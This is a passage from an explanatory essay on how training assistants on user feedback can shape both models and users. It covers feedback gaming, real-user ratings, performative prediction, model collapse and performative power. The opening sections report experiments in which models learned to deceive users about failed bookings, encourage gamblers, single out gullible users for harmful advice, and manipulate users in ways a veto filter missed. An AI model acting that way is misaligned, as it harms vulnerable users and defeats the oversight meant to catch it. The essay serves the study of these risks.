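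When every simulated user was open to bad answers, the model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged gamblers, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", so that they would reward a harmful answer. Profiles in the context implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. With only 2 percent of users gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The separation argument predicts this because, when the profile marks the group reliably, the group's size affects only how many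 examples the model has to learn from, not which policy is best.

Further tests varied the clue:

- With the profile removed but fairly revealing messages, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster.
- With messages that gave little away, it struggled to tell users apart after one turn but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the rest.
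- With profiles that differed only in favourite colour, it learned that people who liked red were gameable and people who liked blue were not.

The colour test is the most informative because a taste for red has nothing to do with being gullible. A model can use any detail that happens to correlate with generous ratings. But half the users in these tests were gameable, and at that share even a mediocre clue is worth following. The 2 percent result relied on a profile that made it almost explicit who was vulnerable. Together, these findings don't establish that a model would pick out a 2 percent minority from weak clues, and Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

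### Why the safeguards did poorly

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training set. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which would have falsely reassured a developer relying on those tests. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's even without the safety data. Tests that give the model no sign of a vulnerable user can't be expected to elicit behaviour that it shows only to vulnerable users.

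The second safeguard was a "veto" model that removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The veto model missed much of this, although it was given the failed tool call and instructions that described hiding an error as deception. Training therefore still rewarded the assistant for manipulation that the filter didn't recognize.

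Language models played all the users, so the results don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Some of the situations were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice reliably enjoyed it. The experiments also don't show individual capture. Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as to people's values. In the therapy conversations, each simulated user was either gameable or not from the start, so the model could find users who already rewarded harmful answers but had no opportunity to make others do so.

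### What real users reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same incentive in real feedback on Claude. They searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which a user might end up with false beliefs or leave value judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

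The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief with the assistant's help still rated the conversation above average. Users who had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, often by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average. Training on thumbs ratings would therefore reduce the harms users recognize but do little about the rest.

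Anthropic's reward model did not simply reproduce this bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each, and used a standard reward model to select the best. This neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much. The result is somewhat reassuring about one company's training, but the grader was noisy, and a neutral reward model does not reduce such answers. The comparison of ratings is also limited because it covers different conversations and doesn't show how the same user would have rated a better answer.

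In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A person in crisis may well reward sound advice, so this figure doesn't measure how many users are gameable and isn't comparable to the 2 percent in the simulations.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) fitted a reward model to the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. The reward model took up to ten turns of the conversation as input, so its scores could depend on anything the user had disclosed there. In an A/B test, the assistant trained most heavily on this signal received 28 percent more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also used "bye" in 2.8 percent of its messages, up from 0.72 percent, because people tend to give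 hearts to warm farewells. Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation and not by type of person, so their results don't show whether the model treated some users differently from others in the same situation.

### What models do with a political label

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested the separation argument more directly in a small side experiment in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, their study of rival models. They trained one copy each of three open models on a balanced mixture of synthetic Democratic and Republican preferences, and labelled the user's party in every example. They then asked each model 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely, once with each party label.

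Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19 to 24 percent of the questions, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3 to 4 percent, with almost no consistent political direction. The results for GPT-OSS-20B varied with the wording of the prompt. Pooled feedback can therefore teach a shared model to answer groups of users differently, but even a perfect clue to a user's party doesn't guarantee that it will. Mistral still gave both parties the same answer on at least three quarters of the questions, perhaps partly because the two parties' favourite answers sometimes coincide. Each model was trained only once, so the gap between Mistral and Qwen could also be partly due to chance.

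Commercial assistants are rarely told a user's political party, but memory gives them richer clues about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) finds that memory profiles are associated with more agreement sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Profiles did not have this effect in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it builds poor ones, and user context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), summarizing the same research, reports that mirroring of a user's outlook depends on whether the model can infer that outlook. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

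### Feedback that stays with one user

Some newer methods don't pool feedback. One of them, Wang and colleagues' UPSHIFT, adds a user's average correction to the model's internal activity, and it is a useful test of how personal such feedback is. Its best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The researchers also gave five of the simulated users corrections taken from other people. The users' own corrections did better by only 32 to 72 points, which amounts to winning 55 to 60 percent of the time. Much of the improvement seems to have come from things that most of the simulated users wanted.

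Other methods change parameters for each user. *WASP* (2026) keeps the main model frozen and gives each user a small set of additional parameters, which it updates as that user's history grows. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model directly on a user's replies to its answers. Over 1,500 interactions, the model learned three compatible preferences in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an assistant that runs on the user's own computer and offers help unasked. It records a 1 for each suggestion the user accepts and a 0 for each one the user rejects, and rewrites its own instructions accordingly.

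In a system with user-specific parameters, a click that would hardly count in a large pool is weighed only against the same person's other clicks. The system can therefore adapt to a user who resembles no one else, and an unusual weakness that would disappear in a pool can determine what it learns. Williams and colleagues expected such parameters to worsen the effects they found. There is also a theorem that a platform's performative power, its capacity to change its users, is greatest when it can personalize.

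*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalization but warns that a system might gradually shift a person's wishes towards its own objective and then appear to serve those wishes. Such a shift would happen over months, and a system would need more than a good profile of the person to produce it.

### What capture over months would require

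Take the lonely man whom an assistant might coax into preferring its company to his friends'. Suppose he would rate a candid answer 0.7 in every session. A clinging answer would get 0.6 at first, but after one session he would come to like it and rate it 0.9. Over ten sessions, candour earns 7.0 and clinging earns $0.6 + 9 \times 0.9 = 8.7$. Offline training on single responses compares 0.6 with 0.7 in the first session and chooses candour. To choose clinging, it would have to credit the first answer with later rewards:

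$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in session $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Single-response training has $\gamma = 0$ between sessions.

That rules out accepting a lower score today to make a user more pliable tomorrow, but short-sighted training can still influence people when the answer that pleases them now also happens to change them. If the clinging answer had scored 0.75 immediately, ordinary training would have picked it, and the man's tastes would have shifted as a by-product.

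Memory gives a model part of what it needs to target individuals, because it carries information about a person from one session to the next. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which each interaction updates the system's picture of the user, which then guides its next action. But an agent that remembers a person isn't necessarily rewarded for changing that person. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the notes an agent takes for future sessions, and rewards it for recording the preferences a simulated user has expressed. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) rewards answers that fit a user's known preferences, inferred from a long history. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), preferences do change, but the researchers change them, for example by swapping a favourite drink from Coke to Sprite, and test whether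 the agent adapts. None of these methods rewards an agent for changing a user's preferences. The tests couldn't detect such influence either, since the simulated users' preferences don't respond to what the agent does.

Recommender companies are further along with long-horizon rewards. Pinterest's method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) trains on what users did after seeing an item, as a stand-in for long-term value. Published work on assistants has mostly approached this indirectly. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. They name retention as a future training target but warn that such distant signals are hard to model.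 Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two, though they expect better methods to change that.

Selecting finished models by retention avoids the technical difficulty. A developer can train several versions on single responses, give each to a different group for some weeks, and keep the one whose users come back most. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) analysed a similar procedure that repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth of a set of models with copies of the best. They noted that this selection can favour parameters that change the model's own users or inputs, even if training within each round considers only immediate reward.

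OpenAI has used return rates to help choose between versions of a model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was one of a handful of candidates in an A/B test, and that four employees said users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair reading of many return visits, but return rates also rise when people can't stay away.

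Choosing one of five candidates conveys at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, far too little to specify a strategy for each user. The choice can still favour a model that has already learned to treat some users differently. If one candidate raises the daily return rate of 2 percent of users from 50 to 100 percent and leaves the other users as they were, average retention rises by one percentage point. With 100,000 users in each group, the sampling error on a single day's difference would be about 0.2 points, so the test would easily detect that candidate's advantage. The average would not show that the whole gain came from 2 percent of users.

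## What happens when a model is retrained on people it has influenced?

A developer who retrains an assistant fits the new version to ratings that the previous version helped shape. Over many rounds, the assistant and its users could stabilize, or they could move further and further from where they started.

Economists have argued about a similar loop. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect and still be right, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this history in a survey of the field. The reply proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that anyone would find it by forecasting, watching what happens and trying again,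 which is roughly how retraining works.

### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop a precise form. They start from a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each deployed model $\theta$ the distribution of data that its deployment produces. Retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; R\big(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{now}})\big),$$

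where $R(\theta,\mathcal{D})$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$, and the loss measures how badly the model fits one record. In words, the developer finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model produces, deploys it, and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. It idealizes real retraining, because it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round.

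One of their examples, a biased coin, is easy to adapt to an assistant. Suppose a model forecasts what share of programmers will prefer a brief answer to a long one, and the assistant gives brief answers more often when the forecast is higher. When the forecast is 50 percent, 70 percent of programmers prefer brief answers. Each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the actual share by 2 points, because people get used to what they receive.

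A forecast of 70 percent therefore produces a population in which 74 percent prefer brevity. Retraining raises the forecast to 74 percent, which raises the share who prefer brevity to 74.8 percent, and with further retraining the forecast soon settles at 75 percent. At that point the model is performatively stable, meaning that it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

A performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest loss after deployment, counting its effect on the data. In this example, that model forecasts that 83 percent of programmers will prefer brief answers, though only 77 percent would after its deployment. But a population split 77 to 23 is easier to predict than one split 75 to 25. If the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for a programmer who prefers brevity, 0 for one who doesn't), the more predictable population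 reduces the loss by more than the exaggerated forecast adds to it.

### When the loop settles

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the model moves the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

The left side is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the model has no influence on the data. In the programmers' case, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

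The theorem also involves two properties of the loss. Its curvature $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. Its smoothness $L$ is an upper limit on how much the pull of a record on the parameters can change when the record changes. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\kappa}{L},$$

retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon L/\kappa$.

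The proof compares two starting models. The populations they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models. By smoothness, the gradients of the expected loss on those populations differ by at most $L$ times that amount. Because of the curvature, the best fit moves by at most the change in gradient divided by $\kappa$. One round of retraining therefore leaves the two models at most $\varepsilon L/\kappa$ times as far apart as they were. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same point. For the programmers, $\kappa$ and $L$ are equal, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance to 75 percent falls from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

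Dropping an assumption can break the result. If every 10 points on the forecast added 12 points to the actual share, a forecast of 70 percent would produce a share of 94 percent. The next round would reach 100 percent, with every programmer preferring brevity, and stop only because a share can't go higher. Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has no curvature, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss in which retraining flips between two extreme models forever.

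Retraining can also fail to settle when people's behavior changes suddenly at a cutoff. Suppose a traffic app forecasts congestion on a road from 0 to 1, and every driver avoids the road if the forecast is at least one half. If the app forecasts 0, the road fills, so the app retrains to 1. The road then empties, and the app retrains to 0. No forecast is stable, because any forecast below one half fills the road and any other forecast empties it. Such cutoffs are common. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating falls below a set line, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates jump at the line.

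The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, because the loss of a large neural network lacks the required curvature in its parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later version that measures sensitivity in terms of a model's predictions and relaxes this requirement. This version fits neural networks better, but applying it to an assistant would still require showing that the assistant's users respond weakly enough.

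### Past the threshold

Beyond the threshold, a stable point can be hard to find by any method, not just by retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once $\varepsilon L/\kappa$ rises slightly above 1, finding a stable point becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This result concerns the worst cases, so a particular loop may still settle. Developers could add curvature by penalizing large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong enough penalty may remove the meaningful equilibria.

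Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They proved that any no-regret learning method yields such a mixture, however people respond. A method has no regret if its average loss over time comes to match that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

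If the traffic app fits each forecast to all the outcomes collected so far, not just the latest one, its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and approach one half. The road still fills and empties, but the forecasts no longer swing between extremes. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) likewise found that reusing data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Developers who keep old feedback in the training set may therefore be damping the feedback loop without meaning to.

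A stable point can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates never count against it. If a model answered everyone briefly and its users had all come to like brevity, it would pass every check against their ratings.

### Learning and steering

There are two ways to lower the loss after deployment. A developer can fit people as they are (learning) or move them to where they are easier to fit or more profitable (steering). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. If $\phi$ is the model currently in use and $R$ is the average loss, as before, then

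$$R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - R(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}} .$$

The learning term is the new model's loss on today's users. The steering term is the change in that loss because the new model changes the users. In the programmers' case, with a forecast of 75 percent in use, the figures are:

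| Forecast | Loss on today's users | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 83% | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

Retraining compares models on data already collected, so it uses the middle column and keeps the accurate forecast. In this sense, plain retraining only learns. It can still influence people, since it moved the programmers from 70 to 75 percent on its way to the stable point, but it doesn't favour a model because of that model's influence.

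An A/B test can favor the exaggerated forecast if it runs long enough for users' habits to shift, because it then measures the last column. This can happen without anyone intending it or even knowing that the forecast is exaggerated. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should help it notice harm that builds up slowly. But longer tests also give a version more time to change its users in ways that improve its results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a platform's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering users.

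*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tested the effect of selection with a small forecasting task. A learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict in the next round. With ordinary training, forecasts stayed close to zero. With selection, which repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, the surviving learners often forecast more than 0.5.

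The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender, where seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic. Selection among 20 recommenders raised accuracy faster and moved users' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time, so weak models may look safe in such a test even when stronger ones wouldn't be. The simulation assumed that articles influence interests, and it does not measure how large that influence is in people.

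This can also happen without selection. In another test, a common reinforcement learning method that counted only immediate reward still learned, in three runs out of five, to give up reward in one round for more in the next. Its consecutive actions were so similar that training credited the current action with reward produced by the previous one.

The researchers also tried a remedy, rotating learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own influence. For an assistant, that would mean moving users between versions during an A/B test. Rotation nearly eliminated the problem in the small tasks but did not work well in the recommender simulation.

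### Retraining towards a stable signal

The convergence theorem covers weak influence, but a popular assistant might influence its users strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, handles that case by assuming that people's average response is $a f^* + b f$, where $f$ is the deployed model's predictions, such as how long people will watch each video. The stable signal $f^*$ is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the deployed model, perhaps the quality of the video, and $a$ is its strength. The number $b$ measures the model's influence, which arises because the platform shows people more of what it predicts they will watch.

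Training with squared loss sets each prediction to the average response. If the developer adds a penalty of strength $d$ on large predictions, the result shrinks by a factor of $1+d$:

$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{a f^* + b f}{1+d}.$$

The deployed model may also change which videos people look at. This doesn't change the formula as long as every video still gets some views, because the best prediction for each video depends only on the responses to that video.

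When $b$ is positive and below $1+d$, the loop converges to $\frac{a}{1+d-b}\,f^*$. With $a=0.2$, $b=0.9$ and no penalty, the limit is $2f^*$, and the gap to that limit shrinks by 10 percent each round. At the limit, nine tenths of the response comes from the model's influence and one tenth from quality. The model still ranks the videos correctly, because every prediction is the same multiple of quality.

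If $b$ rises to 1.5, the gap grows by half each round and the loop diverges. Adding a penalty of $d=1$ changes the update to $0.1f^* + 0.75f$, which converges to $0.4f^*$. Regularization usually stops a model from fitting noise, but here it stops the model's own influence from growing without bound.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose the stable signal is 1 for a careful answer and 0.5 for a flattering one. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the careful answer 0 and the flattering one 1. The table lists the careful answer's score first.

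| Setting ($a=0.2$) | Start | Round 1 | Round 7 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0.9$, $d=0$ | 0 / 1 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 1.00 | 2 / 1 |
| $b=1.5$, $d=0$ | 0 / 1 | 0.20 / 1.60 | 6.4 / 20.3 | none |
| $b=1.5$, $d=1$ | 0 / 1 | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

In the middle row, the scores grow without limit, and the flattering answer's score stays about three times as high as the other's. The first model's mistake persists because the feedback loop amplifies it as fast as it amplifies the signal. In the other two settings, the order is correct by round 7.

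With $b=0.9$, closing 90 percent of the gap takes 22 rounds of retraining, so the time depends on the release schedule. It would take more than four years at the pace of OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates in a year, and under five days on the five-hour cycle that Cursor reached with Composer. But Hardt's formula assumes that people's habits respond fully before each retraining, and they probably don't respond within five hours.

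The effect of a penalty also depends on what it pulls predictions towards. Hardt's penalty pulls them towards zero, whereas assistant developers usually penalize straying from a reference model. If the reference model is fixed and its predictions are $r$, the limit is $(a f^* + d\,r)/(1+d-b)$. With $a=0.2$, $b=1.5$ and $d=1$, that is $0.4f^* + 2r$. The loop is stable, but the reference model's predictions count five times as much as the stable signal $f^*$. If the reference is the previous version of the model, the penalty slows the loop without stabilizing it, and the gap grows by 25 percent a round instead of 50.

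If only the ranking matters, a developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches that of the stable signal for any positive $b$, unless the first model is the exact opposite of that signal. Each round multiplies a measure of the angle between the predictions and the stable signal by at most $b/(a+b)$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=9$, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2 percent a round, so convergence could be too slow to be practical.

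### Do preferences contain a stable signal?

Some of what users rate clearly has a stable signal behind it. Code runs or fails, and a restaurant is open or closed on Mondays, whatever the assistant has led people to expect. It is much less obvious that such a signal exists for tone, length or warmth. If someone likes effusive answers mainly because she has had two years of them, her ratings may reflect little that the model hasn't influenced.

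In Hardt's formula, with $a=0.2$, $b=0.8$ and no penalty, retraining would end exactly at $f^*$ if tastes were fixed. Suppose instead that tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model in each round. Retraining still settles, but at a blend of two thirds users' original tastes and one third the first model's leanings, so accidental leanings in the first release permanently become part of what people want. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller model in which tastes and outputs move together.

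Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to populations that both respond to the model and drift independently. Hardt also considers this case. If influence stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the first model's effect fades and later models follow the moving signal, though they may never settle. He also shows that when the signal and the influence are constant, $b$ can be calculated from three successive versions of a model.

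Uneven influence is a more serious problem, because it can reverse a ranking even when the stable signal is fixed. Hardt lets $b$ vary from item to item, so the limit for each item is its own stable part divided by $1+d-b$. Suppose people's liking for flattery grows readily with exposure ($b=0.9$), while their liking for careful answers hardly changes ($b=0.2$). With the same signal as before and no penalty ($d=0$), the careful answer ends at $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and the flattering one at $0.1/0.1=1$. The worse answer ends up four times higher because exposure increases people's liking for it more.

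A penalty with $d=1$ changes the scores to 0.11 and 0.09, which puts the careful answer narrowly ahead. A larger $d$ makes differences in influence matter less, but it also shrinks every score.

A stable signal isn't necessarily a good one, though Hardt's example of video quality suggests that it is. People liked flattery before chatbots existed, and Sharma and colleagues found that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's help still gave above-average ratings. If that tendency doesn't depend on the assistant, it is part of $f^*$, and retraining will converge on it along with the other stable parts of the signal.

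### Will the loop end in model collapse?

A related worry is model collapse, which concerns text more than tastes. It is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when developers train on synthetic data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if as little as 0.1 percent of the data is synthetic.

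Hardt reaches a more reassuring result for language models trained on a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the mixture is synthetic, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by $\lambda$. With 10 percent fresh real text, the gap shrinks by 10 percent a round, as it did with $b=0.9$. The gap still closes if the real share falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough that the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite.

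Keeping every old batch steadied the traffic app, but here it also slows this down considerably, because the early models' output, including their mistakes, never leaves the pool. If the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, and each round adds nine parts synthetic text to one part real, about half of the original gap remains after 1,000 rounds.

These formulas assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they leave out how rare content disappears. If one answer in a thousand mentions a minority view and the next training set contains a thousand answers, the chance that none of them mentions it is 37 percent. In a loop with no fresh data, the view is then permanently lost. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment in which diversity vanished with probability one, and argues that researchers should study single sequences of models because developers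 can't afford to train many sequences and average them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think the popular fear of model collapse is exaggerated. They found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, some of which conflict. When an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off, one group of researchers called this collapse, while another took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided. The alarming results mostly assume that developers throw away all their data after each round and train only on the latest model's output, which they don't do. When synthetic text accumulates alongside real text, the average error need not grow without limit.

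Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The 0.1 percent result concerns how much a model gains from additional data, and it could hold even if the model never got worse. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare material will be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. In the simplest mathematical model, the time until everything is lost grows with the size of the training set, and they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing. That estimate is for total collapse, and a minority view could disappear far sooner.

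Their forecast also concerns pre-training on text from the web. In a feedback loop, by contrast, users choose among the model's outputs before the developer trains on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on outputs chosen according to a reward eventually maximizes the expected reward. Such training is therefore a form of preference training, and it can reduce the variety of outputs even when people's preferences never change.

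Suppose an assistant writes answer A half the time and answer B the other half. Users see two drafts and pick A 60 percent of the time when the drafts differ. Training on the picks raises A's share to 55 percent. A second round raises it to 60 percent, and after 20 rounds it is about 99 percent, though users are still split 60 to 40. This collapse builds up over many training runs, even though each run reproduces its training data exactly, whereas the preference collapse described by Xiao, Li and colleagues happens within a single run.

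The standard protection is to mix in reference data at each round, meaning training data from a source the model has not influenced. If a fifth of every training set comes from people who write without the assistant and produce A 60 percent of the time, A's share settles at 75 percent. Without selection by users, it would have returned to 60 percent under Hardt's formula. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) likewise calls mixing in real data a partial remedy, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards so that no single preference shapes every round.

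For assistants, the closest thing to reference data may be the judgements of paid annotators, which remained the main reward in training Meta's AI characters. But annotators use chatbots too, so their judgements count as reference data only to the extent that chatbots haven't changed their tastes.

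## What is performative power?

Performative power is the largest average change in participants that a platform could cause by any action in a stated set. Whether retraining settles or diverges depends on how strongly a model changes the people who use it. The formulas for retraining assume a value for that strength, while performative power measures it for a whole platform. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed the measure with antitrust regulators in mind, because the usual measures of market power suit online services badly. The Lerner index measures how far a company can raise its price above the cost of producing one more unit, which means little when the service is free. Market share is easier to calculate, but counting accounts can mislead because someone can open accounts with three services and use only one.

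### The definition

Let $M(f)$ be the average distance that an action $f$ would move the platform's $n$ participants. Then

$$M(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z_i,\,z_i^{f}\big)\big],\qquad P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}M(f).$$

Here $z_i$ is the current data about participant $i$, and $z_i^{f}$ is what the data would be if the platform took action $f$. The set $\mathcal F$ contains the actions available to the platform. $\mathbb E$ is the average over chance, and $\sup$, the supremum, is the largest value that the actions reach or come arbitrarily close to.

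For each action in the set, such as a new system prompt, we measure the distance between each participant's data with and without the action, then average the distances over all participants. $P$ is the largest of these averages. In this invented example, four users rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100, and the company could make the assistant argue for rent control or present both sides.

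| User | Now | Assistant argues for it | Assistant presents both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Average distance moved | | 6.25 | 10 |

Presenting both sides moves people further, so $P$ is 10. This action leaves the average opinion at 50, because the two sceptics move up by as much as the two supporters move down. $P$ still includes all of this movement, because a distance is never negative.

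The calculation doesn't require knowing what the company wants, how it makes money, how many rivals it has or why people respond. One user may find the assistant's argument convincing, and another may hear it from a friend. Both changes count because $z_i^{f}$ describes what would happen if the platform took the action for everyone.

Random variation in users' answers can look like an effect of the assistant's actions. Suppose a user answers 45 or 55 at random, whatever the assistant does. Two independent answers differ by 10 points half the time, so the formula would give an average distance of 5 for an action with no effect. Recording each person's average answer avoids this. Similarly, when Hardt and colleagues study what viewers watch, they record each viewer's probability of choosing an item.

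### Opinions and writing style

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) calls performative power a "family of definitions", because the formula has no specific meaning until someone chooses a population, the data to record, a distance and a set of actions. The original paper's main example is a video platform. The participants might be creators, with data on the length and type of their videos, or viewers, with data on how long each one spends watching radical content. The same change in the ranking algorithm could affect creators a great deal and viewers hardly at all.

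For an assistant, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Opinions | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in one country | Office workers who write in English |
| Data | Answers to 20 policy questions, each from 0 to 100 | Sentence length and use of bullet points in messages written without the assistant |
| Distance | Average difference per question | Difference in each feature, divided by its standard deviation across workers, then averaged |
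| Actions | Versions the company could release next month | Default settings for length and format |

The population includes adults who never use the assistant, and they bring the average down. If 30 percent of adults use it and an available change would move those users by 10 points on average, $P$ for all adults is at least 3 points. For writing style, the data includes only messages people wrote themselves, because text drafted by the assistant would change as soon as the model's style did, even if nobody's own writing had changed.

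Sentence length and bullet points also need a common scale. Suppose an average worker's sentences grow from 14 to 17 words and the standard deviation across workers is 6 words, a change of 0.5 standard deviations. If the share of her messages with bullet points rises from 10 to 20 percent and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, that change is also 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. For opinions, $P$ is measured in points on a survey scale. Comparing the power in half a standard deviation of style with the power in 3 points of opinion requires deciding how much each matters.

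The hardest choice in calculating $P$ is which actions to include. A company could presumably move opinions further by having its assistant lie than by changing its tone, so $P$ depends on whether lying is included. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) models institutions that let people respond to one model while using another to decide their outcomes, and treats this as a way of exercising performative power. A regulator could reasonably calculate $P$ twice, once with only lawful actions and once with every action the company is technically able to take.

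### How much a company can gain by steering

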